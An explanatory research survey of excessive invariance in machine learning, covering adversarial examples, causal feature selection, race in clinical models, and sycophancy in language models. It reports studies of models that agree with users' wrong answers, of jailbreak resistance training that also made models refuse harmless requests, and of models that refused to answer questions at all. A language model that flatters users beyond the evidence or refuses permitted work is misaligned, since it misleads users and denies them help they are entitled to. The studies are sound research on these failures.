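An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail. Most research concerns small alterations that leave the right answer the same but change the model's output. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) describe the opposite failure, in which the right answer changes and the output stays the same. If $D$ is the classifier and $o$ is an oracle that always knows the right answer (in practice, a person), then $x^*$ is an invariance-based adversarial example for $x$ when

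$$D(x^*) = D(x) \quad \text{but} \quad o(x^*) \neq o(x)$$

To find such inputs, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network whose every step is reversible, so its final list of numbers keeps all the information in the picture. The classifier uses only some of these numbers, $z_s$, and ignores the rest, $z_n$. Running the network backwards on $z_s$ from one picture and $z_n$ from another produces a new picture.

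The new picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network's error rate on normal pictures was 29.5%, close to that of common networks at the time. A different technique produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152, so the failure was not limited to reversible networks.

Nobody had asked these networks to ignore the content of the picture. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every feature that reveals it. Once a few features are enough, the network can become invariant to the others. They therefore added a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trained the network to make it fail. The reasoning uses mutual information $I$, a measure of how much one quantity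 reveals about another:

$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s \mid z_n)$$

The total on the left is fixed because a reversible network loses no information. Reducing the first term on the right therefore forces the used numbers to carry more of the information about the label. Ganin and colleagues had used a similar contest between classifiers to remove information from a representation, but here the contest makes the classifier depend on more of the picture.

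Jacobsen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They added a clue to each training picture, a single pixel whose position revealed the digit, and left it out of the test pictures. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training pictures but got 73.8% of the test pictures wrong. The reversible network got 57.1% wrong with standard training and 34.7% with the second classifier. When the clue was the texture of the background, the second classifier reduced the reversible network's error rate from 73.7% to 60.0%. These error rates are still high for such an easy task. A developer who knew about the clue could more simply delete it, but the method does not require anyone to identify it.

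### One radius for every input

Training against ordinary adversarial examples can create the same kind of excess invariance deliberately. The developer picks a radius $\varepsilon$ and trains the model to keep the right label under every change $\Delta$ up to that size, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x + \Delta) \neq y\}\Big]$$

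The label $y$ stays fixed, so this objective assumes that no change within the radius alters the right answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that meeting the objective causes errors when this assumption fails. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into a recognisable member of another class. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model that meets the training goal for $x$ must misclassify the altered picture.

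Since $\varepsilon^*(x)$ differs between inputs, a radius that suits one can be too large for another. Suppose turning one picture of a 3 into a 5 takes a change of size 4, and turning another takes a change of size 7. A radius of 5 is then safe for the second picture but too large for the first.

A separate radius for each picture would not solve the problem either. Moving the first 3 sideways might be a change of size 9, although it is still a 3. Any radius below 4 leaves the model unprotected against the sideways move, and a radius of 9 forces it to classify the 5 as a 3. The same problem occurs in photographs. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of size 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

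A better measure of distance could avoid this, but it would have to place every picture closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. With such a measure, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled picture. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the measure is as hard as the original classification problem.

### Digits relabelled by people

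Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They altered 100 test digits automatically under each of three limits, and one of the researchers edited another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people gave the digit the same new label.

Changing a small number of pixels, about 26 on average, succeeded for 55 of the 100 pictures. Letting every pixel change by up to 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, succeeded for 21, and a limit of 0.4 succeeded for 37. Editing by hand at the 0.4 limit succeeded 88% of the time. The table shows how often models gave the digit that people now saw in the successful automatic alterations.

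| Model | Few pixels changed | All pixels, up to 0.3 | All pixels, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training with a radius of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Defence against changes to a few pixels | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every defended model did worse than the undefended one, though the samples are small, especially in the middle column. The undefended model was also far from reliable, so removing the defence reduces this failure but does not eliminate it.

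Even a mathematical guarantee did not help. One defence was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered pictures at that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the labels people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original label was still right even after the picture had become a different digit.

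Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models with radii from 0 to 0.4. A larger radius made the models more robust to ordinary adversarial examples but less likely to change their prediction when the digit had changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that models with such defences were more vulnerable to invariance-based attacks.

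The trade-off appeared even with a small radius. Models trained with a radius below 0.1 were more vulnerable than the undefended model. A model trained with a radius of 0.2 also did worse than the undefended model on changes of 0.3 or more, although ordinary robustness extends very little beyond the training radius.

### Robust features that are spurious

A model can learn such an invariance and still score well because the usual test data rarely reveal the mistake. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and may include nothing like the altered pictures. Tramèr and colleagues explain the problem with a simplified task, which reduces to two features. The label is $y = \pm 1$, and the core feature is always right but small:

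$$x_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}y, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1 - p \end{cases}$$

Suppose $p$ is 95% in the training and test data but about 50% in the wider world. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can always reverse the sign of $x_1$ but never the sign of $x_2$. Training for robustness to changes of this size therefore pushes the model to rely on $x_2$, the spurious feature. The resulting model is 95% accurate on the test data, even under attack, but no better than guessing elsewhere. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a similar feature, because it predicts the digit 8 fairly well and still does so when each pixel changes by up to 0.4.

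In this task, randomising $x_2$ during training would make the model rely on $x_1$. Tramèr and colleagues tried a similar remedy on MNIST by also rotating and shifting the digits slightly, which never changes the right answer. This correct invariance made the models agree with people more often, but those trained with a large radius, which imposes an incorrect invariance, still did worse than the undefended model.

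Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness of this kind. They expected the trade-off to appear on photographs once models became robust to larger changes. Their experiment does not cover the image models of 2025 and 2026, where the size of the effect would depend partly on the radius developers choose.

### A correct invariance with small margins

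An invariance can reduce adversarial robustness even when it is right for every input. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two grey pictures, one with a white dot and the other with a black dot. The dot's position does not matter, so a classifier loses nothing relevant by ignoring it. The paper considers circular shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

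Let a grey pixel be 0, a white one 1 and a black one −1, and let each picture have $d$ pixels. A linear classifier without the invariance can separate the two pictures with a margin of 2, the full distance between them. A linear classifier that must give the same answer for every shift can use only the picture's overall brightness:

$$f_{\text{dc}}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i$$

This is $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the white dot and $-1/\sqrt{d}$ for the black one, so the margin shrinks to $2/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.07 in a picture of 28 by 28 pixels. Darkening every pixel by slightly more than 1/784 makes the classifier label the white dot as black, although a person would see no difference.

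The margin is so small because of the rule the network learns, not because of shift invariance alone. A rule that adds the brightest and darkest pixel values and checks the sign of the sum is also shift-invariant, but changing its answer takes a change of about 0.71, however large the picture is. Singla and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a very wide convolutional network with built-in shift invariance learns the fragile brightness rule instead, and a real network in their experiment was similarly fragile.

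Singla and colleagues report the same tendency on real data. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, fully connected networks were more robust than shift-invariant convolutional ones. Those designs differ in many ways, so it is more informative that making a convolutional network less shift-invariant improved its robustness. On photographs, older networks with strong shift invariance, such as ResNet and VGG, were less robust than early transformers, though these also differ in many other ways. They also cite a 2020 study by Kamath and colleagues, which found that training networks to be more invariant to rotation made them less robust to adversarial examples. These comparisons also predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

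## Do models that drop unstable features do better on real data?

Models that drop unstable features have mostly not done better on tabular data (records in rows and columns, such as survey answers or hospital charts). In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested a common version of this approach, which is to use only features that cause the outcome. Causes are supposed to remain predictive when circumstances change, while other correlations may not. In all 16 prediction tasks, which covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, models with every available feature were at least as accurate as models with only causal features, within statistical error. This held both on data like the training set and in a new environment.

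### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt classified the features by hand, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it. The wider set of "arguably causal" features also includes those that may both influence the outcome and be influenced by it, and those whose influence on the outcome is plausible but uncertain. They called a feature anti-causal if it is a result of the outcome.

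For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change how they eat and may gain weight from insulin. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both.

For each task, one part of the population served as the new environment, and the models trained on the rest. The table shows five of the tasks.

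| Task | New environment | All features | Causal or arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a presidential election | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | People who are overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Patients with Medicare insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

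With each set of features, they trained neural networks, boosted decision trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) and several methods designed for distribution shift. They tried 50 settings per method and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, so the new environment had no influence on the choice. Besides accuracy, they measured the shift gap:

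$$\Delta = \text{accuracy in the new environment} - \text{accuracy in the training environments}$$

A model that loses accuracy in the new environment has a negative gap. In 7 tasks, the gap was significantly worse for models using causal features than for models using all features. The causal model had a better gap only when predicting deaths in hospital, and its gap was small there because it predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

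The comparison with strictly causal features is lopsided. The five causal features for deaths in hospital are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, which are unlikely to predict death as well as thousands of measurements from intensive care. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models that used only causal features did little more than predict the majority outcome.

The arguably causal features give a fairer test. Models that used all features were still at least as accurate, within error, as models that used only these, but their shift gaps were indistinguishable in 15 tasks. This is strong evidence that dropping the other features did not make models more robust, but weaker evidence that keeping them helped much.

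The choice of features also mattered more for some tasks than for others. Judging from the published plots, accuracy in the new environment differed between feature sets by roughly 20 percentage points for income but only one or two for diabetes, where always predicting the same outcome was nearly as accurate.

Nastl and Hardt ran one check that does not depend on judging which features are causes. For each task, they drew 500 random subsets of the features and looked for any that did significantly better in the new environment than the full set. They found a few, all in the task of predicting whether a student using an online learning tool solves a problem at the first attempt. Every one of these subsets left out the skill that the problem tested, such as rounding. Dropping this feature improved robustness even though it was one of the clearest causes in the study. They could not explain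 the result, but it shows that a feature can be a cause without being reliable everywhere. They also illustrate this with research on class sizes, where smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

In the five tasks that had anti-causal features, models using only those features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. Testing a feature on its own is therefore a poor way to decide whether to drop it.

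### Invariance methods against ordinary training

In the eight tasks with enough training environments, Nastl and Hardt also tested IRM and four related methods, which search for invariance automatically. None did better than standard models using the hand-picked, arguably causal features. The methods may have found something close to the causal features, or they may have predicted poorly.

Earlier benchmarks had similar results. Nastl and Hardt report that when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many such methods on image datasets in 2020, none systematically beat ERM. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), the source of 14 of the 16 tasks, cites the same finding from several collections of image and language tests. Waterbirds, where Group DRO had a large advantage, is built around one known feature that fails, unlike benchmarks of naturally occurring shifts.

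*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, revisits the same feature sets. The table gives average accuracy in new environments. V-REx, a method related to IRM, penalises differences in error between training environments.

| Method | Causal | Causal or arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
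| ERM, neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Moving from causal to arguably causal features helped every method. Adding the remaining features helped two methods and slightly hurt three. This qualifies the earlier finding, because a developer who drops only the features with no plausible influence on the outcome may lose nothing, and may gain a point with some methods. But Reddy and colleagues averaged each method over five random settings instead of tuning it, so small differences in the table mean little. The lack of tuning probably also makes IRM and V-REx look worse than they are, because their performance depends heavily on the strength of their penalty.

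### Hidden conditions that change between environments

Nastl and Hardt suggest one reason that using every feature works. If environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, the same predictor is best in all of them, and a developer should use every available feature to approximate it as closely as possible.

Reddy and colleagues consider the case where the relation between features and outcome does change. They attribute the change to a hidden confounder, an unrecorded condition that influences both the features and the outcome. A state's economic policy, for example, may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. Like the previous action in Noisy MountainCar, a feature that doesn't cause the outcome can still give a model information about the hidden condition.

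A small constructed example shows how. Let $U$ be the hidden condition, constant within each environment but different between them, and let $X$ be an observed cause of the outcome $Y$:

$$X = U + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X - 3U + \text{noise}$$

Within any environment, $Y$ rises by 1 when $X$ rises by 1. But if $U$ has mean 0 and variance 4 across environments, and the noise in $X$ has variance 1, a regression on the pooled data gives a slope of −1.4. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

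In a new environment where $U = 3$, $X$ averages 3 and $Y$ averages −6. A model that uses the true causal effect of $X$ but not $U$ predicts 3 on average, which is off by 9. The pooled regression gives the effect of $X$ the wrong sign, yet it predicts −4.2 on average, which is off by only 1.8, because $X$ also carries information about $U$. If the data also include a feature $W$ that equals $U$ but has no influence on $Y$, the rule $X - 3W$ is right on average in every environment. Dropping $W$ because it isn't a cause of $Y$ would remove the feature that makes this stable rule possible.

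The benefit depends on $W$ continuing to track $U$. If $W$ were recorded with the wrong sign in the new environment, the prediction would be 12, which is off by 18, twice the error of the model without $W$.

Reddy and colleagues tested a similar set-up on simulated data, and error fell as they added features that tracked the hidden condition. Their more general theory is less secure. Let $E$ be the environment, $\hat Y$ the model's prediction and $\Phi$ its representation, with $I$ standing for mutual information as before. They claim that under hidden confounding

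$$I(Y; \hat Y) = I(\Phi; Y \mid E) - I(\Phi; Y \mid \hat Y)$$

The first term on the right is the information that the representation gives about the label within each environment, and the second is the part that the final prediction doesn't use. The formula doesn't hold in general, because the first term should be $I(\Phi; Y)$, without the condition on $E$, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose $Y$ nearly copies the representation, and $Y = 1$ in 10% of cases in one environment and 90% in another of equal size. The representation then gives about 1 bit of information about $Y$ overall but only about 0.47 bits within each environment. A hidden confounder with a tiny direct effect on $Y$ would leave these numbers almost unchanged. The formula therefore doesn't establish that developers should maximise what the model learns within environments, or that making environments look alike has no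 value in itself.

Their measurements of real data also need correcting. For seven of eight datasets, they estimate the change in the relation between features and label, $I(Y; E \mid X)$, at between 1.9 and 2.1. A yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit, so these values are impossible. Combining their other three measurements by the chain rule for mutual information gives values between 0.02 and 0.42 for the eight datasets. These values are still consistent with some change in every dataset, but a much smaller one, and a hidden confounder is only one possible cause.

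A follow-up paper, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), argues that boosted trees cope well with hidden confounding because they implicitly sort the data into suitable environments during training. This would fit the table above, where boosted trees did best. A decision tree can use one feature differently depending on the value of another, so it can learn rules that vary by context without anyone labelling the contexts.

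### Shifts that the benchmarks leave out

The splits in these benchmarks involve real changes, such as training a model to predict blood pressure on people of lower weight and then testing it on people who are overweight. But each task mostly divides a single survey or database, so the questions and recording practices are largely the same in the training and test data. Nobody in the data was trying to fool the model either, whereas someone who knew that a benefits agency used a particular feature might change it.

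Nastl and Hardt themselves point to two medical examples where causal reasoning may have helped. In one, researchers used hospital records to identify pneumonia patients at low risk of dying, who might safely be treated at home. Patients with a history of asthma died less often than others, but only because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A model that learned this correlation would recommend treating asthma patients at home, without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

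The other example concerns models trained on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002. When the hospital replaced its information system in 2008, it also changed how it recorded measurements, and models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Accuracy held up surprisingly well when the researchers had grouped different recordings of the same bodily quantity into one feature. The models then ignored how staff had entered a measurement but still used the measurement itself.

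Some recent evidence on tabular data is more favourable to causal methods. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new features from the original ones, guided by an approximate causal structure. In three tests, which moved from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. A competing system that built features from correlations did worse in two of the three tests than a model with only the original features. The causal structure only mildly influences which features the system builds, and the model doesn't have to discard any, so the result is compatible with keeping all the original features. It also shows that adding features found by searching for correlations can hurt performance.

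### Family history in cancer prediction

This question also arises in medicine, where many clinical formulas use a patient's race and medical societies have been removing it. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a case where race affects how reliable another feature is. They predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black and the rest White.

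A family history of the disease is a risk factor, but a model can use it only if the patient knows about it and someone records it. Black participants were more likely not to know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%) and less likely to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%), although slightly more of them developed the cancer. This suggests that having no known family history was weaker evidence of low risk for them.

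The researchers fitted one model without race and another that included race and let the weight on family history vary by race. The table converts the fitted weights into odds of cancer for people who are otherwise alike. The odds in each column are relative to that column's first row.

| Participant | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no known family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
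| White, known family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no known family history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, known family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

Reported family history was informative for White participants but almost uninformative for Black participants. A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, which is too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. Race here resembles the context feature in the two-context model that Ghosal and colleagues analysed, although race is also associated with the outcome in its own right. Zink and colleagues think this association reflects differences in screening, access to care and environment, among other things.

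The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race corrected much of this and raised the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Adding race barely improved the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who develops cancer above one who doesn't. The AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and hardly changed among White participants.

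These results support the argument against blanket removal, with two qualifications. First, adding race gave the model both a general adjustment for race and a separate weight for family history, and the published comparison doesn't separate their effects. The general adjustment probably explains most of the change in who counts as high-risk, since about nine in ten participants had no known family history. Second, the test patients came from the same study as the training patients. A model trained to disregard family history for Black patients would be wrong at a clinic that recorded it carefully for everyone.

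### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models at new hospitals, and removing features looks better there. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or the absence of any finding, then tested them on images from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Some networks used ordinary training, while others used Group DRO or the adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues, which here removed information about age, sex or race from the representation.

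To measure how much demographic information a network encoded, the researchers froze its representation and trained a new classifier to predict the patient's group from it. They compared this measure with the fairness gap, the difference between groups in how often the network missed disease. Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations they highlight.

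The corrective methods worked well on new X-rays from Boston. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and the adversarial method could close this gap while keeping overall performance similar.

But fairness in Boston was a poor guide to fairness elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of condition and demographic attribute, the correlation between the two was as high as 0.98 (for fluid around the lungs and age) but negative in five cases. A developer who picked the network with the smallest gap in Boston would often miss the one that was fairest elsewhere. Picking the network that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps on average over 42 combinations of dataset, condition and attribute. Among the training methods, the adversarial one did best.

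The published p-values make this result look more certain than it is. Some are as small as $10^{-117}$, which a rank test on two sets of 42 results cannot produce. They apparently come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the results, and taking more resamples can shrink the p-values without adding data from any more hospitals.

Yang and colleagues also warn of "levelling down", where the fairness gap shrinks because the better-served group does worse. They considered only networks whose overall performance was close to the best ordinary network's, which limits levelling down but doesn't rule it out. In Boston, the fairer networks had larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

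*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) suggests that the problem persists in a newer kind of model, trained on both images and text. The study tested one such model on five public collections of chest X-rays. The model encoded much more demographic information than radiologists could detect, and its fairness gaps were larger than theirs.

### What differs between the two cases

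In the cancer study, race indicates how reliable the family history is, which varies between patients. Nothing else in the model provides that information, and the remaining features are weak, as the AUC of about 0.61 shows. An X-ray usually contains direct evidence of the condition, so a network that ignores the patient's race still has good evidence, and it gives up a correlation that may differ at the next hospital. In the terms used earlier for driving, the core features are poor in the cancer study and good in the X-rays.

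The two studies also measured different things. Zink and colleagues looked mainly at whether predicted risks were accurate for each group within one population, while Yang and colleagues looked at whether error rates were equal across groups in new populations. When groups have different rates of disease, a model generally can't meet both standards, so each study might have favoured the other policy if it had used the other study's measure. Neither study tested a race-adjusted risk model at a new site, which would be the most direct comparison.

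Yang and colleagues don't recommend removing demographic information in every case. Where an attribute directly affects the disease, as sex does for breast cancer, they argue that a model's reliance on it should match the size of the true effect. Race may affect disease indirectly, for instance through income, and that relation can change with place and time. In such cases, they leave the decision to the people who deploy the model.

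Using race as an input can also do direct harm. An older formula for kidney function raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, based on the conjecture that they had more muscle. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), this made their kidneys appear healthier than they were and delayed both diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. The formula applied the same correction to every Black patient, whereas Zink's model used outcomes to estimate how informative a recorded feature was in each group.

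Medical societies had removed race from standard formulas for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean by May 2026, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026). At least 42 clinical calculators have used race or ethnicity. Reviews of clinical algorithms have found that they can widen or narrow disparities whether or not race is an explicit input. When a model's input is images or free text, it is often unclear whether the model uses race at all.

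## Does the problem arise in language models?

The problem does arise in language models, and the clearest evidence concerns corrections from users. Developers train models not to give in when a user insists on a wrong answer, but in several experiments this training also made models reject right answers. The same problem could arise with retrieved documents that contradict what the model learned in training, and with answer length, since a long answer may contain padding or needed detail. There is less direct evidence that ignoring these two cues does harm.

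### When a user disagrees

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with a user more than the evidence justifies. Ignoring users' opinions altogether would prevent this, but the model would also lose useful information from users who know the subject.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 60% confident in A. The user then says the answer is B. If the user is right with probability $r$, whichever answer is correct, Bayes' rule gives the confidence the model should now have in A:

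$$P(A \mid \text{user says } B) = \frac{0.6\,(1-r)}{0.6\,(1-r) + 0.4\,r}$$

Confidence in A should fall from 60% to 14% if the user is right 90% of the time, but stay at 60% if the user is right half the time. A model that ignores the user's opinion stays at 60% in both cases, which is correct only in the second. A model should switch to B whenever the user is right more than 60% of the time.

If the model's confidence is accurate, ignoring both users' opinions gives 60% accuracy with each. Using the opinions selectively gives 90% with the expert and 60% with the guesser, which raises the average but not the worst case. As in the driving example, ignoring the cue reduces robustness when the cue is reliable in the cases where the model's other evidence is poor. This could easily happen with users who ask about their own company's software or about events after the model's training. If the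 model alone is 60% accurate on experts' questions but 80% accurate on guessers' questions, using the opinions selectively raises the worst case from 60% to 80%.

*BASIL* (2025) describes a test based on the same rule. The test collects a model's probabilities before and after the model sees the evidence, then compares the later probabilities with those Bayes' rule gives. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, also use the rule as a standard for judging an update, but point out that a conversation rarely reveals how reliable a source is.

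### Training a model to ignore the opinion

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a cue. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) recorded GPT-3.5 Turbo's reasoning about a question, added a sentence in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer, and trained the model to give its original reasoning in reply. This method uses augmentation to teach counterfactual invariance, as in the earlier restaurant review example.

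The method needs no correct answers, because the model's own earlier response is the target. For the same reason, it would teach the model to ignore the suggestion even if users were nearly always right.

Chua and colleagues measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it. Training lowered this figure from 23 to 3 percentage points, compared with 16 for a control model trained on its own answers without suggestions. Across eight kinds of cue absent from training, the average fell from 43 to 27. When asked "Are you sure?", for example, the model changed a correct answer 50% of the time before training and 17% afterwards. Training helped much less when the prompt contained a whole argument for a wrong answer.

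Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models and added a version that works on a model's internal activations. Let $h_{t,l}$ be the activations at word position $t$ and layer $l$. Training minimises the distance between the activations for the prompt with the cue and those the original model had for the clean prompt:

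$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{prompt with cue}) - h^{\text{original}}_{t,l}(\text{clean prompt}) \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

They compared activations only over the text that both prompts end with. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Before training | Consistent answers | Consistent activations |
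|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the unaltered questions fell by at most 2.5 points and sometimes rose. But those questions contain no opinion, so accuracy on them doesn't measure whether the trained models still use a correct one. The users always suggested wrong answers, in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to disregard users' suggestions completely would get an excellent score. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much and that their tests were not exhaustive.

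They did measure a side effect when they used the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts that surround a harmful request with text meant to get past a model's refusals. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer consistently cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless, jailbreak-like requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%.

This loss probably isn't a case of too much invariance. The right response to every jailbreak in the training set was a refusal, so the model could do well by refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak. Doing so means relying on the surrounding text, which an overly invariant model would ignore. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable harmless examples to the training data would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

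Other recent tests of sycophancy also leave out good suggestions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts how often pressure turns a correct answer into an incorrect one, but not the reverse. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that incorrect suggestions lowered the accuracy of every model it tested, most of all when they came with a plausible justification. These results show that models need protection from bad advice, but they don't measure how much accuracy is lost to that protection when the advice is good.

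### Models that reject corrections

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, measured that drawback directly. They had two language models debate trivia questions and recorded several possible replies at each turn. Each reply earned points for giving a correct answer and for leading to correct answers later in the debate. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

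One group of models trained only on examples of resisting a wrong argument, and another trained on a balanced mixture that also included examples of accepting a correct one. In half of the test dialogues, the model started with the correct answer and its partner argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the roles were reversed.

| Model | Training | Right answer kept | Right answer adopted | Overall |
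|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

The smaller model shows the over-correction most clearly. Training it to resist doubled the share of right answers it kept but cut the share it adopted by two-thirds, and its overall accuracy fell. The larger model's results are harder to interpret because some of its resist-only training runs produced models that refused to answer questions at all. These refusals probably account for part of the drop to 13.7%.

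Balanced training improved both abilities in both models, so in this setting a model could learn to resist bad persuasion without becoming stubborn. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the smaller model decided when to change its answer. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to its partner's predicted its decisions with 96% accuracy. How confident the partner sounded made no significant difference.

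The balanced model therefore seems to evaluate the proposed answer and not the person proposing it. This works well when the model can recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. It would not help with the expert in the worked example, because there the model still rates A as more plausible than B and would have to take into account that the user is usually right.

Some balanced training data can teach a model to ignore the speaker. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes anti-sycophancy training in which each trivia question appears once with a user who believes the right answer and once with a user who believes a wrong one. This balance keeps the model from learning to always disagree. But users in such data are right half the time, like the guesser in the worked example, so the data give the model no reason to trust anyone's opinion.

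### Resisting pressure and using evidence

A user who asks "are you sure?" gives a model less information than one who quotes a reference book. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested the two kinds of message separately on four small models with public weights. When a model's first answer was right, the user named a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right one, presented either as a reference or as something the user thought.

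The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. A negative number is good in the second column and bad in the last two.

| Questions | Gives in to pressure | Corrected by a reference note | Corrected by the user's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
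| Little-known subjects (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Mathematics (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On fact-checking questions, the model lost more of its ability to use evidence than it gained in resistance to pressure. On little-known subjects, it improved in every respect. The harm therefore doesn't always occur, and quoting only the fact-checking result would be misleading.

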